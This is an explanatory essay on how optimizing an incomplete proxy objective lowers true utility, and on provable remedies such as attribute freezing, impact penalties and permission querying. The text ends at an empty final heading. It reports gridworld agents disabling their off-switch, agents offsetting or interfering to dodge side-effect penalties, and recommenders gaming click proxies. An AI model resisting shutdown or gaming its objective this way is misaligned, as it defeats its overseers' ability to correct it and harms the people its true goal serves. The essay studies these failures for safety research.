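# Provable remedies for over-optimizing an incomplete proxy objective, and what each requires the designer to know

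## How optimizing an incomplete proxy lowers true utility

A proxy objective is a goal that a designer gives an agent in place of what the designer actually wants, usually because the real goal is too hard to measure or write down. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) lists several examples, including test scores as a proxy for education, GDP for welfare, step counts for health, and citation counts for good research. Each proxy is related to the real goal, and improving one often improves the other for a while. With sustained effort, however, a higher score can eventually come with a worse result.

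In economics, Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a version of this problem in employment contracts, using an example from Holmstrom and Milgrom. A school does better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to tie their pay to test scores, because the bonus draws effort away from the parts of teaching that are harder to measure. The same problem arises in artificial intelligence when engineers write a reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour and that an optimization algorithm tries to maximize. A recommender system that maximizes clicks can score very well while filling the page with clickbait.

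True utility is the function of the world's state, or of the agent's behaviour, that the human wants to be high. The proxy is the objective that the agent receives instead. An omitted attribute is a feature of the world that true utility depends on but the proxy leaves out. Gains and losses are measured from a baseline state, the state of the world before the agent acts. Overoptimization means raising the proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. In formal models of the problem, one can prove that overoptimization happens and that certain remedies prevent or limit the loss: holding the omitted attributes fixed, letting a human revise the proxy, stopping early, optimizing mildly, and restricting the available policies.

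### A world with a shared budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model in which the proxy's only fault is that it omits some of what the human cares about. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that the human cares about. True utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function c is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i also has a lower bound bᵢ. The *Alignment Newsletter* compares the cost constraint to a fixed stock of money that the agent can spend on different attributes.

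The human can change the world only through the agent. They pick J of the L attributes, with J < L, and write a proxy that depends on those J alone. The agent then moves the world continuously from the baseline state through feasible states. Beyond this, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the proxy eventually approaches the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The agent is a black box in the sense that its route is unknown, so a theorem about it has to hold for every route it might take. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement that contains the proofs, defends this worst-case reading on the ground that AI systems often act unpredictably.

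A proxy can include every relevant feature and still be wrong. For example, true utility might be a weighted sum of two features, while the designer, not knowing the weights, uses the unweighted sum. Neth points out that the model does not cover this case. The model fits best when the designer's problem is measurement, with some attributes easy to count and others nearly impossible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with content recommendation. The designers of a ranking system care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is their sum, U = A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are finite, which the model represents by the limit A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are hard, and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designers settle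 on the proxy A + B.

The paper describes a starting point with high diversity and well-being, as under a chronological or random ranking, but gives no numbers for it. This worked example assumes a lower bound of 0 for every attribute and a baseline of (2, 2, 6, 6). True utility is 16, and the squares sum to 80, which leaves 20 units of the budget unused.

### Omitted attributes fall to their minimum

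Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if an agent optimizes any continuous, strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes and its path converges, then every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the path settles at a state s\* in which some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound.

1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε. Since the cost function is strictly increasing, this frees some of the budget. The proxy does not change, because it does not mention k.
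2. Spend the freed budget on a proxy attribute j, raising it by some small δ. Since the cost function is continuous, a small enough δ keeps the new state feasible.
3. The proxy is strictly increasing in j, so its value at the new state is higher than at s\*.

But we assumed that the agent's path approaches the highest feasible value of the proxy, so it cannot have settled at s\*. It is enough that the omitted attributes use up budget that would raise the proxy if the agent spent it elsewhere; the agent need not be hostile to them.

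In the recommendation example, the agent therefore reduces diversity and well-being to 0 and puts all 100 units into A and B. Two numbers whose squares add up to 100 have the greatest sum when they are equal, so the agent ends at A = B = √50, or about 7.07. True utility there is about 14.1, down from 16 at the start. The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with U = 20.

The loss does not come at once. One path open to the agent first spends the spare budget and then shifts resources steadily from C and D to A and B:

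| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility U |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (4, 4, 5.83, 5.83) | 8 | 19.7 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Along this path, raising the proxy increases true utility until the proxy reaches 10. By the time it reaches 14, that gain is gone, and the last 0.14 increase in the proxy lowers true utility by almost 2 units.

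The reason lies in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is the slope of true utility divided by the slope of cost, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ), which is the gain in true utility from spending one more unit of resource on that attribute. In the example, the utility slope is always 1 and the cost slope is 2sᵢ, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the baseline it is 0.25 for A and B and about 0.08 for C and D. A unit of budget therefore adds about three times as much true utility when spent on revenue or engagement as on diversity or well-being, so moving resources towards A and B raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities equal 0.1 and no shift helps. At (7, 7, 1, 1) a unit spent on A adds about 0.07, while a unit taken from C removes 0.5. The agent keeps making this exchange because C does not appear in its objective.

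Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that Theorem 1 alone does not establish that the human ends up worse off. If the designers in the example also measured well-being and used the proxy A + B + D, diversity would still have to fall to 0, but the other three attributes would settle at about 5.77 each. True utility would end at about 17.3, above the baseline of 16, so the human would gain even though the agent fully optimized an incomplete proxy.

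### When the loss has no floor

Their second theorem is about how bad things can get. For a number u, call optimization u-costly if every path that takes the proxy to its highest value also leaves true utility at or below u in the long run. (If the proxy only comes near its highest value again and again without staying there, the definition asks for less: true utility must keep returning to u or below.) Theorem 2 then links two conditions and proves that each implies the other:

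- For every u, the set of states with c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every continuous strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the lower bound bₖ is below B.

A set in this kind of space is compact if it is closed and bounded. Here that means, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that either requires more resources than are available or has utility below u. The set in the first condition is defined without the lower bounds.

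Compactness leads to the bad outcome because it limits how high the proxy can go among acceptable states, meaning feasible states with true utility of at least some level u. A continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set, so some acceptable state has the highest proxy value. If bₖ is low enough to leave room, the exchange from the proof of Theorem 1 can take a little from omitted attribute k in that state and give it to a proxy attribute, which raises the proxy. Some feasible state therefore has a higher proxy value than every acceptable state. An agent that takes the proxy to its highest value must eventually exceed the highest acceptable proxy value, and from then on true utility is below u. (If there are no acceptable states, true utility is always below u.) For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that compactness fails, so that some sequence of feasible states goes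 to infinity with true utility never below u. They then construct a proxy that increases along this sequence and a path for the agent that follows it.

The recommendation example can show how the lower bound affects true utility, but it needs one change first. The square of a very negative attribute is large, so such an attribute would use up budget instead of freeing it. Suppose instead that an attribute uses budget equal to its square when it is positive and to its own value when it is negative. C's lower bound stays at 0, the proxy stays A + B, and only D's bound changes. With D's bound at 0, the agent ends at U ≈ 14.1, as before. With the bound at −10, the agent has 110 units to use on A and B and raises each to about 7.4, which leaves true utility at about 4.8. With the bound at −100, it ends at (10, 10, 0, −100), where the proxy is 20 and true utility is −80. A low enough bound on D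 can bring true utility below any given level, and this is the precise sense in which incompleteness is "arbitrarily costly" in the model.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee compactness. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows and must tend to zero. Utility and cost must both be sums of separate terms, one per attribute. Raising any attribute by one unit must always cost at least some fixed positive amount. These conditions work mainly through diminishing returns. Putting more resources into the same few attributes adds less and less utility, while taking those resources from other attributes never becomes less harmful.

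In the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee thought that the requirement of strict increase in every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and restated Theorem 2 as close to a tautology: moving arbitrarily far must eventually hurt unless one can move arbitrarily far without being hurt. Another doubted that a fixed list of numbers with a single total can represent human preferences over broad tasks. The first complaint seems fair as a description of the theorem, but it is hardly an objection to the proof. The theorem adds an exact statement of when the intuition holds, which makes it possible to see where it fails.

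### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth, a philosopher, finds the compactness condition too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

It is too weak because it does not imply any loss of true utility. Neth's example satisfies compactness and has two features, x and y, with true utility x + y, the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and lower bounds of 0. The best state is x = y ≈ 3.32, with utility of about 6.64. An agent that maximizes x alone ends near (4.25, 0), with utility of about 4.25. This is a clear loss if it starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4. The agent would do more damage if y could fall below 0, but as Neth puts it, "The lower bound rescues us." Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only when the lower bounds are low enough, and the actual bounds may not be.

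The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any true utility that is bounded below. If U never falls below some value, then every feasible state counts as acceptable at that level. Ignoring the lower bounds on states, the set of feasible states is unbounded because one can always give up more of something, so compactness fails. Neth passes x + y from the same example through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range between 0 and 1 and preserves order. The ranking of states stays the same and the agent goes to the same bad corner, but the new utility function violates compactness. Neth argues that a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. There are independent reasons to want such a limit, since unbounded utilities cause problems in decision theory under uncertainty.

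I think Neth could fairly say that this second objection is more damaging for anyone who hoped to use compactness as a test.

 A change in the numbers attached to outcomes, with no change in which outcomes are better, should not decide whether a proxy is dangerous.

### Two conditions about balance

Neth's replacements start from Theorem 1, which neither objection undermines. By that theorem, optimizing the proxy drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. Neth then offers two conditions under which a world with those attributes at their minimum is a bad one.

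Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute be above its lower bound in every feasible state that maximizes true utility. Given Theorem 1, fully optimizing the proxy then never reaches such a state. The recommendation example satisfies the condition because C and D are both 5 in the best state. Neth supports the condition with an analogy to bargaining. If the attributes were parties negotiating over a fixed stock of resources, a good settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

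A state can fall short of the best one and still improve on the present one, as the start at (2, 2) showed. Actual Balance, the stronger condition, requires that some omitted attribute k be above its minimum at the baseline, and that every feasible state with k at its minimum be worse than the baseline. By Theorem 1, the agent's final state has k at its minimum, so it is worse than the state in which the agent began.

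The recommendation example does not meet Actual Balance in this exact form, even though the human ends up worse off. If only diversity is set to 0, the other three attributes can still reach 5.77 each, for a true utility of 17.3, which is above the baseline's 16. The same holds for well-being. The loss follows from the weaker premise that every feasible state with all the omitted attributes at their minimum is worse than the baseline. The example meets this premise, since true utility is at most 14.1 when C and D are both 0. The weaker premise is enough because, by Theorem 1, optimizing the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Neth also describes the condition informally in terms of minimizing all the features that the proxy leaves out.

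Neth also defines two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best feasible state minus the true utility of the state where the proxy is highest. Actual proxy loss uses the baseline instead of the best feasible state. For the proxy A + B, the ideal loss is about 5.9 and the actual loss is about 1.9. Measuring true utility properly is therefore worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than about 5.9 units.

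The balance conditions require less information about true utility than compactness does. Actual Balance still holds after any change to the utility numbers that preserves the order of states, and Minimal Balance still holds after any change that keeps the same states ranked highest. A designer could reasonably believe that a world with no diversity and no community well-being would be worse than today's without being able to put a number on either. However, neither condition is enough to determine how soon true utility starts to fall, or whether it rises first. Theorem 1 describes only where the path ends, so predicting these would require further assumptions about how the agent moves.

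### Agents that choose actions

The attribute model represents the agent's behaviour only as a path through states. A second family of models represents the agent's choices directly, and several of the remedies use models of this kind.

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. As Hadfield-Menell describes it, it has a set of states, a probability distribution over the starting state, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. A utility function scores each pair of state and action. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, gives a score received t steps from now a weight of γᵗ, so later scores count for less. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action. Its value is the expected discounted sum of the resulting scores.

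An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with visits discounted by a factor of γ per time step. Suppose a recommender with γ = 0.9 makes three recommendations, always from the same state: clickbait, a documentary, then clickbait again. The occupancy of clickbait is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and that of the documentary is 0.9. The policy's value is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its score. If the proxy counts clicks and scores clickbait 3 and the documentary 1, this mixed policy is worth 6.33 on the proxy. If true utility scores them −1 and 2, the policy's true value is −0.01. Showing clickbait every time raises the proxy value to 8.13 and lowers true utility to −2.71, while showing only documentaries gives 2.71 on the proxy and 5.42 in true utility. A policy's occupancies are the same under either scoring function, which makes them convenient for comparing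 a proxy with true utility, or one policy with another.

A base distribution is a probability distribution over actions that the designer already trusts, often drawn from what people have done in the same situation. A reference policy is the counterpart for sequences of decisions. It is a trusted policy, and the designer compares a new policy with it and keeps the new policy close to it. Either can serve as the point of comparison, as the baseline state does in the attribute model. The optimizing agent is then judged by whether it does worse than the trusted behaviour would have done. The mathematics need not include the omitted attributes, and the proxy and true utility are two ways of scoring the same behaviour.

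In both families, a remedy can guarantee no loss against the baseline, a bounded loss, or the optimum. In the recommendation example, no loss means that true utility ends at 16 or more, and the optimum is 20. A loss bound of 2 units would already allow the true utility of 14.1 that results from optimizing the proxy A + B. Each guarantee depends on what the designer knows before the agent starts, such as which attributes the proxy omits, how sensitive true utility is to each of them, or how harmful the trusted behaviour is at its worst. This knowledge cannot be complete because, as one of the NeurIPS referees remarked, a designer who had the true utility function could give it to the agent and would not need the proxy.

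## Holding the omitted attributes at their baseline

Overoptimization occurs when the agent lowers an omitted attribute to raise a proxy attribute. The most direct remedy is to let the agent change the proxy attributes freely but require it to keep every omitted attribute at its value in the baseline state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the resulting guarantee as Proposition 2. Write s_J for the proxy attributes, s_K for the omitted ones and s⁰ for the baseline state. The designer chooses any non-empty set of proxy attributes and gives the agent the proxy

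Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰),

which is true utility with the omitted attributes set to their baseline values. In every state where s_K = s_K⁰, the proxy and true utility are then the same number. The proof is a single substitution: U(s) = U(s_J, s_K) = U(s_J, s_K⁰) = Ũ(s_J). As long as the agent stays among such states, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility, and overoptimization cannot occur. The proof uses nothing about the shape of U or of the cost function, so it also covers the true utilities with a lower limit that Neth used against the compactness condition.

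In the recommendation example, content diversity (C) and community well-being (D) stay at 6 and use 72 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue (A) and engagement quality (B) share the other 28, so each rises from 2 to √14, or about 3.74. True utility rises from 16 to about 19.48. It cannot reach the maximum of 20 because that requires slightly less diversity and well-being than the baseline, and the agent may not reduce either. The size of the gain depends on which attributes are in the proxy. If the designers put C and D in the proxy and froze A and B at 2, true utility still could not fall below its baseline, but it would reach only about 17.56. To reach the optimum, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine freezing with repeated revision of the proxy.

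One NeurIPS referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called Proposition 2 "more a definition than a theorem". That is accurate, since the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise. Hadfield-Menell later restated the result as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximizes the proxy subject to the budget and to s_K = s_K⁰. The difficulty is that the second constraint refers to exactly the attributes the designer left out of the proxy, often because nobody could measure them or had thought of them.

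### When the omitted attributes drift

A real agent will disturb the omitted attributes at least a little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no approximate version of Proposition 2, but one follows from the same substitution and one further assumption. Suppose that a change of one unit in any omitted attribute never changes U by more than λ, whatever values the other attributes have. Let the drift be the total distance that the omitted attributes have moved from baseline, the sum of |s_k − s_k⁰| over all of them. The change in true utility splits into two parts:

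U(s) − U(s⁰) = [Ũ(s_J) − Ũ(s_J⁰)] + [U(s_J, s_K) − U(s_J, s_K⁰)].

The first bracket is the proxy gain. In the second only the omitted attributes change, so it is at least −λ × drift. Therefore

true gain ≥ proxy gain − λ × drift.

In the recommendation example, λ is 1. Suppose C and D fall from 6 to 5.5. They then use 60.5 units of budget, leaving 39.5, so A and B can each rise to about 4.44. The proxy gain is about 4.89 and the drift is 1, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 3.89. True utility rises by exactly that amount, to about 19.89, because each unit of drift here reduces true utility by the full λ. This is more than the gain of 3.48 under a strict freeze. At full optimization of A + B, the proxy gain is 10.14 and the drift is 12, so the bound allows a loss of up to 1.86, which is the loss that occurs.

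λ has to hold over the whole range through which the attributes might move. If true utility included the natural logarithm of diversity instead of diversity itself, the marginal value of diversity would be about 0.17 at the baseline of 6 and about 2 at a level of 0.5. If the designer measured λ only at the baseline, it would be wrong once diversity became scarce.

The bound also suggests an objective for the agent: the proxy gain minus w × drift, for some weight w. If w is at least λ, the agent's score can never exceed the true gain. Staying at the baseline scores 0, so the highest available score is at least 0, and an agent that attains it leaves true utility no lower than it was. The following outcomes are for the recommendation example with different weights:

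| Weight w | Final state (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70) | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16) | 19.0 |
| 1 | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| 2 | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 19.5 |

The weight of 1 reaches the optimum because it happens to equal the true value of a unit of diversity or well-being. Any weight above about 1.6 makes the agent leave C and D alone, which leaves the human half a unit worse off. A weight that is far too low brings the loss back.

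An impact penalty is a term added to an agent's objective to penalize the agent for moving the world away from a baseline. The version above still needs a list of the omitted attributes to compute the drift. Researchers have looked for a substitute that works without the list.

### A world where nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the objective u − μR, where u scores the task (such as filtering spam), R measures the agent's impact, and μ is the weight of the penalty. They cap u at a value the agent can easily get close to, so that the agent has little to gain from accepting a large penalty.

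Their baseline is the world in which nobody switched the agent on. To make such a world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. The agent estimates two probability distributions over future worlds, one given that the signal arrived and one given that it did not. R measures how far apart these distributions are.

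For one candidate measure, the designers pick millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values is a cell, and R is the largest difference, over all cells, between a cell's probability with the agent on and with the agent off. The variables need not be measured precisely or be things that people value. Armstrong and Levinstein include them because an agent that took control of large resources would probably disturb some of them. Under this measure, R cannot exceed 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities, so μ has to be large compared with the whole range of u.

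Other candidates replace the variables. One measures how much learning that the agent was on would change the expected value of any utility function in a large set. Another measures how much future data an ideal observer would need to reach ten-to-one odds for or against the agent having run.

All of these measures count changes that the agent can predict. Any action alters the future in countless small ways, and chaotic processes magnify some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an agent that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote depends on the meal and decides a very close election. They want making the breakfast to count as low impact, since many other small events could have swung the election.

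The paper contains no theorem or experiment, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge several problems, including how to set μ. A cautious designer could start with a μ so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. This would work in the recommendation example, because the outcome changes smoothly with the weight. In general, however, Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may even be no safe setting. If the mere news that the agent had acted would change economic policy or the development of AI, every useful action has a high impact.

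They get around this by exempting the impact that the designer wants. For example, the designer can leave the content of the agent's message out of R, so the penalty applies only to other routes of influence. The penalty then gives no protection against the message itself. A more elaborate proposal uses two agents to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One computes the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each has to be low-impact only on the assumption that the other is off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each agent can give its correct coordinate without a penalty. Since both are in fact on, the laser hits. The scheme fails if either agent can observe that the other is running.

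### The growing tree and the choice of baseline

Unlike freezing attributes at their starting values, comparing with a world without the agent allows for changes the agent did not cause. Another NeurIPS referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked what a frozen attribute means in a world that changes by itself. If a tree is growing in the environment and the proxy does not mention its height, the agent has to keep cutting it back to its original height. The referee concluded that freezing applies only where the agent is the sole source of change, and still held this view after the rebuttal. The referee added that freezing might be a bad idea even if it were easy to implement.

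Proposition 2 still holds in the tree's world, but its guarantee is weaker than it looked because it compares the outcome only with the starting state. If the human's world was improving anyway, the agent can leave the human better off than at the start but worse off than if it had done nothing.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated environment made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to walk to a goal square, which it can do just as quickly with or without touching the dish. Some penalties for departing from the starting state make the agent take the sushi off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the person has eaten the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues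 call this interference.

An inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The tree grows and the person eats in that state too, so neither event adds to the penalty. But this baseline has a different fault when the task is to prevent something. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after the rescue the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every step. The agent can therefore collect the reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

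*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this with a stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. Rescuing the vase then adds to the penalty only once, at the moment of the rescue, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with the future in which it does nothing from the current step on. This requires a model that can predict both futures.

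The method also requires that doing nothing be harmless. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since a crash would spill the coffee in the car anyway, the agent is not penalized for spilling it. Following the road would be a better default, but specifying it requires the designer to know something about the task, and the penalty was supposed to work without such knowledge.

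### Penalizing the loss of options

After choosing a baseline, the designer must still decide how to measure the world's difference from it. A simple measure is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. But under this measure, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred receive the same maximum penalty, because the agent can't return to the baseline after either. An agent that has to do one irreversible thing then has no reason to avoid doing others.

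Krakovna and colleagues replace this with relative reachability. The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can, with an optional discount for the number of steps. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states of the environment:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x.

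Their example is a world with two vases and no discounting, which has four states: both vases whole, only the first whole, only the second whole, and neither whole. From the first state the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4. The penalty is larger when the agent does more damage, even though no one told the agent that vases matter.

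In the tests, an agent learned by trial and error in each gridworld. The results for the discounted form of relative reachability show the effect of the baseline:

| Gridworld and desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi: leave the dish on the belt | fails | passes | passes |
| Vase: rescue it and leave it off the belt | passes | fails | passes |
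| Box: avoid pushing it into a corner | passes | passes | passes |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each test. They tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored highest on a performance function hidden from the agent, which represents the designer's true preferences. The successes therefore show that a suitable weight exists in these small worlds, but not how a designer who lacks the true utility function would find it. The paper's proofs cover only how the different definitions of reachability relate to one another, and Krakovna and colleagues call for theory on which design choices create bad incentives. The exact measure also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

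Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, uses a more general measure than reachability: the agent's ability to score well on a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each function, the agent estimates the highest discounted score it could still obtain after taking an action, and the highest it could obtain after doing nothing for a step. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these estimates, divided by the total obtainable after doing nothing so that the functions' units do not matter. An agent that breaks factory equipment loses the ability to score well on the many functions that involve the equipment. Turner and colleagues expect its attainable score on the unknown correct objective to fall too, so protecting many arbitrary objectives should often protect the right one.

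Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, provably converges with probability 1 when the agent uses this penalized reward, meaning that its estimates settle down. The theorem does not limit how much true utility the resulting policy may lose.

The evidence for safety comes from five gridworlds, with tasks such as reaching a goal without pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. Turner and colleagues drew 30 random auxiliary functions for each trial, and found that as few as five were enough to avoid the side effect in the crate world. This supports their idea that being able to achieve one goal is linked to being able to achieve others, at least in worlds of that size.

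The penalty weight mattered here too. Reaching the goal ends the episode and every auxiliary score drops to zero, so the scaled penalty for reaching it is exactly 1. With a task reward of 1 and the default weight of 0.67, the agent's net reward for reaching the goal is 0.33. If the weight is above 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes. In the crate world, the side effect came back when the weight was too small.

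The simplest version of the method failed a test in which the agent should let itself be shut down, because the penalty for disabling the off-switch was too small. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it disables the switch at once, it can obtain 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it waits a step, it can still disable the switch then and obtain 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch makes the difference between running forever and shutting down. Turner and colleagues propose comparing the two futures after several idle steps, by which time the switch has either worked or not.

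The same case explains why they penalize increases in attainable utility as well as decreases. Staying on increases what the agent can achieve compared with shutting down, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage it from disabling the off-switch. In tests with the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents disabled the off-switch when penalized only for decreases, but not when penalized for any difference. They add that the stricter penalty can also impede desirable changes.

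A penalty that preserves options may not preserve true utility. Suppose the recommender could restore diversity and well-being at any time by going back to its old ranking. Moving from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) would then be reversible, and relative reachability without discounting would give it a penalty of zero, even though true utility falls from 16 to 14.1. Turner and colleagues see this as less of a defect than it seems, because they treat reward design as a game of many rounds in which the designers watch the agent and correct its objective. On that view, the penalty is meant to keep mistakes correctable, and its benefit depends on somebody noticing and correcting them.

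*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee about outcomes. It extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight while the agent is running. The adjustment uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that set thresholds from observed errors, and gives a finite-sample guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This addresses the problem of choosing the weight, which the gridworld tests share. However, a limit on the rate can still permit a single disaster, and adjusting the weight from experience presumably requires someone to recognize undesirable outcomes when they happen.

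### Asking a human which features may change

Impact penalties treat all changes alike unless the designer specifies otherwise. An agent can instead hold features fixed by default and ask for permission to change the ones that matter to its task. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) develops this approach for factored Markov decision processes, in which a state is a list of features such as the agent's location, the position of each box and whether each door is open.

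The agent knows how its actions affect every feature and sorts the features into three groups: free ones it may change, locked ones it must never change, and unknown ones it has no instructions about. It treats unknown features as locked until it is told otherwise. Zhang and colleagues call a policy safely optimal if it earns the most reward among the policies that never enter a state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

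A linear program finds such a policy whenever one exists. Its variables are the policy's occupancy measures, written x(s, a) for action a in state s. The program maximizes the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a), where r is the reward. Its constraints keep the occupancies consistent with the environment's transition rule and set x(s, a) to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

Their running example is a robot that has to turn off a switch in another room. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet. The next two require the robot to open a door and move either box 1 or box 2, and the slowest goes around the boxes but still uses the door. A third box and another door are never in the way. The robot does not know whether it may dirty the carpet, move the boxes or open the door.

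Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the human, so the agent first works out which ones are relevant. A feature is relevant if, for some possible set of permissions, the best permitted policy would change it. The algorithm first finds the best policy with no unknown features locked and records what it changes, which in this example is the carpet. It then locks the carpet and solves again, which adds box 1 and the door, and continues with other combinations of the features found so far. It ends with four relevant features, and a pruning rule lets it skip 11 of their 16 possible combinations.

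Theorem 1 states that the algorithm finds every policy that could be best under some set of permissions. The proof takes any set L of locked features and divides it into those the algorithm found relevant and the rest. The algorithm has already found the best policy with only the relevant features locked. That policy changes none of the rest, since otherwise the algorithm would have counted them as relevant, so it respects every lock in L. Since it is the best policy under fewer restrictions, it is also the best under L.

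The agent may then ask one question about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by minimax regret. A question's maximum regret is the most that another question of the same size could have improved the resulting policy, across all possible permissions. The agent asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the human has already allowed the door and forbidden the carpet. For illustration, let the slow route be worth 5, the route that moves box 1 be worth 8, and the route that moves box 2 be worth 7. The agent may ask about one box. If it asks about box 1, the worst case is that only box 2 is movable, so the agent takes the slow route for 5 when it could have had 7, a regret of 2. If it asks about box 2, the worst case is that only box 1 is movable, and the regret is 8 − 5 = 3. The agent should ask about box 1 because the worst-case regret is smaller.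 This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how likely the human is to agree.

Two further theorems shorten the search without changing its result. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which a smaller set of features is certain to contain a best question. Theorem 3 lets the agent discard a new question by comparing it with one it has already evaluated. The comparison uses the features changed by the policy that produces the evaluated question's maximum regret. If the evaluated question covers every one of these features that the new question covers, the new question's maximum regret cannot be lower.

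In some tasks, every policy changes at least one feature without permission, as with the robot before it is told about the carpet or the door. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same three researchers, addresses this problem with an agent that tries to ask about as few features as possible until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

The guarantees about permission are stronger than anything proven for the general impact penalties. If the model is right and the human answers correctly, the agent never changes a feature without permission. But an "unknown" feature in this framework is one that the agent already has in its model, and whose changes it can predict, without knowing whether it may change it. The framework also compares features with their initial values, so the problem of the growing tree recurs. If the tree's height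 is not a free feature, every policy that lets the tree grow counts as unsafe.

### What the designer must know

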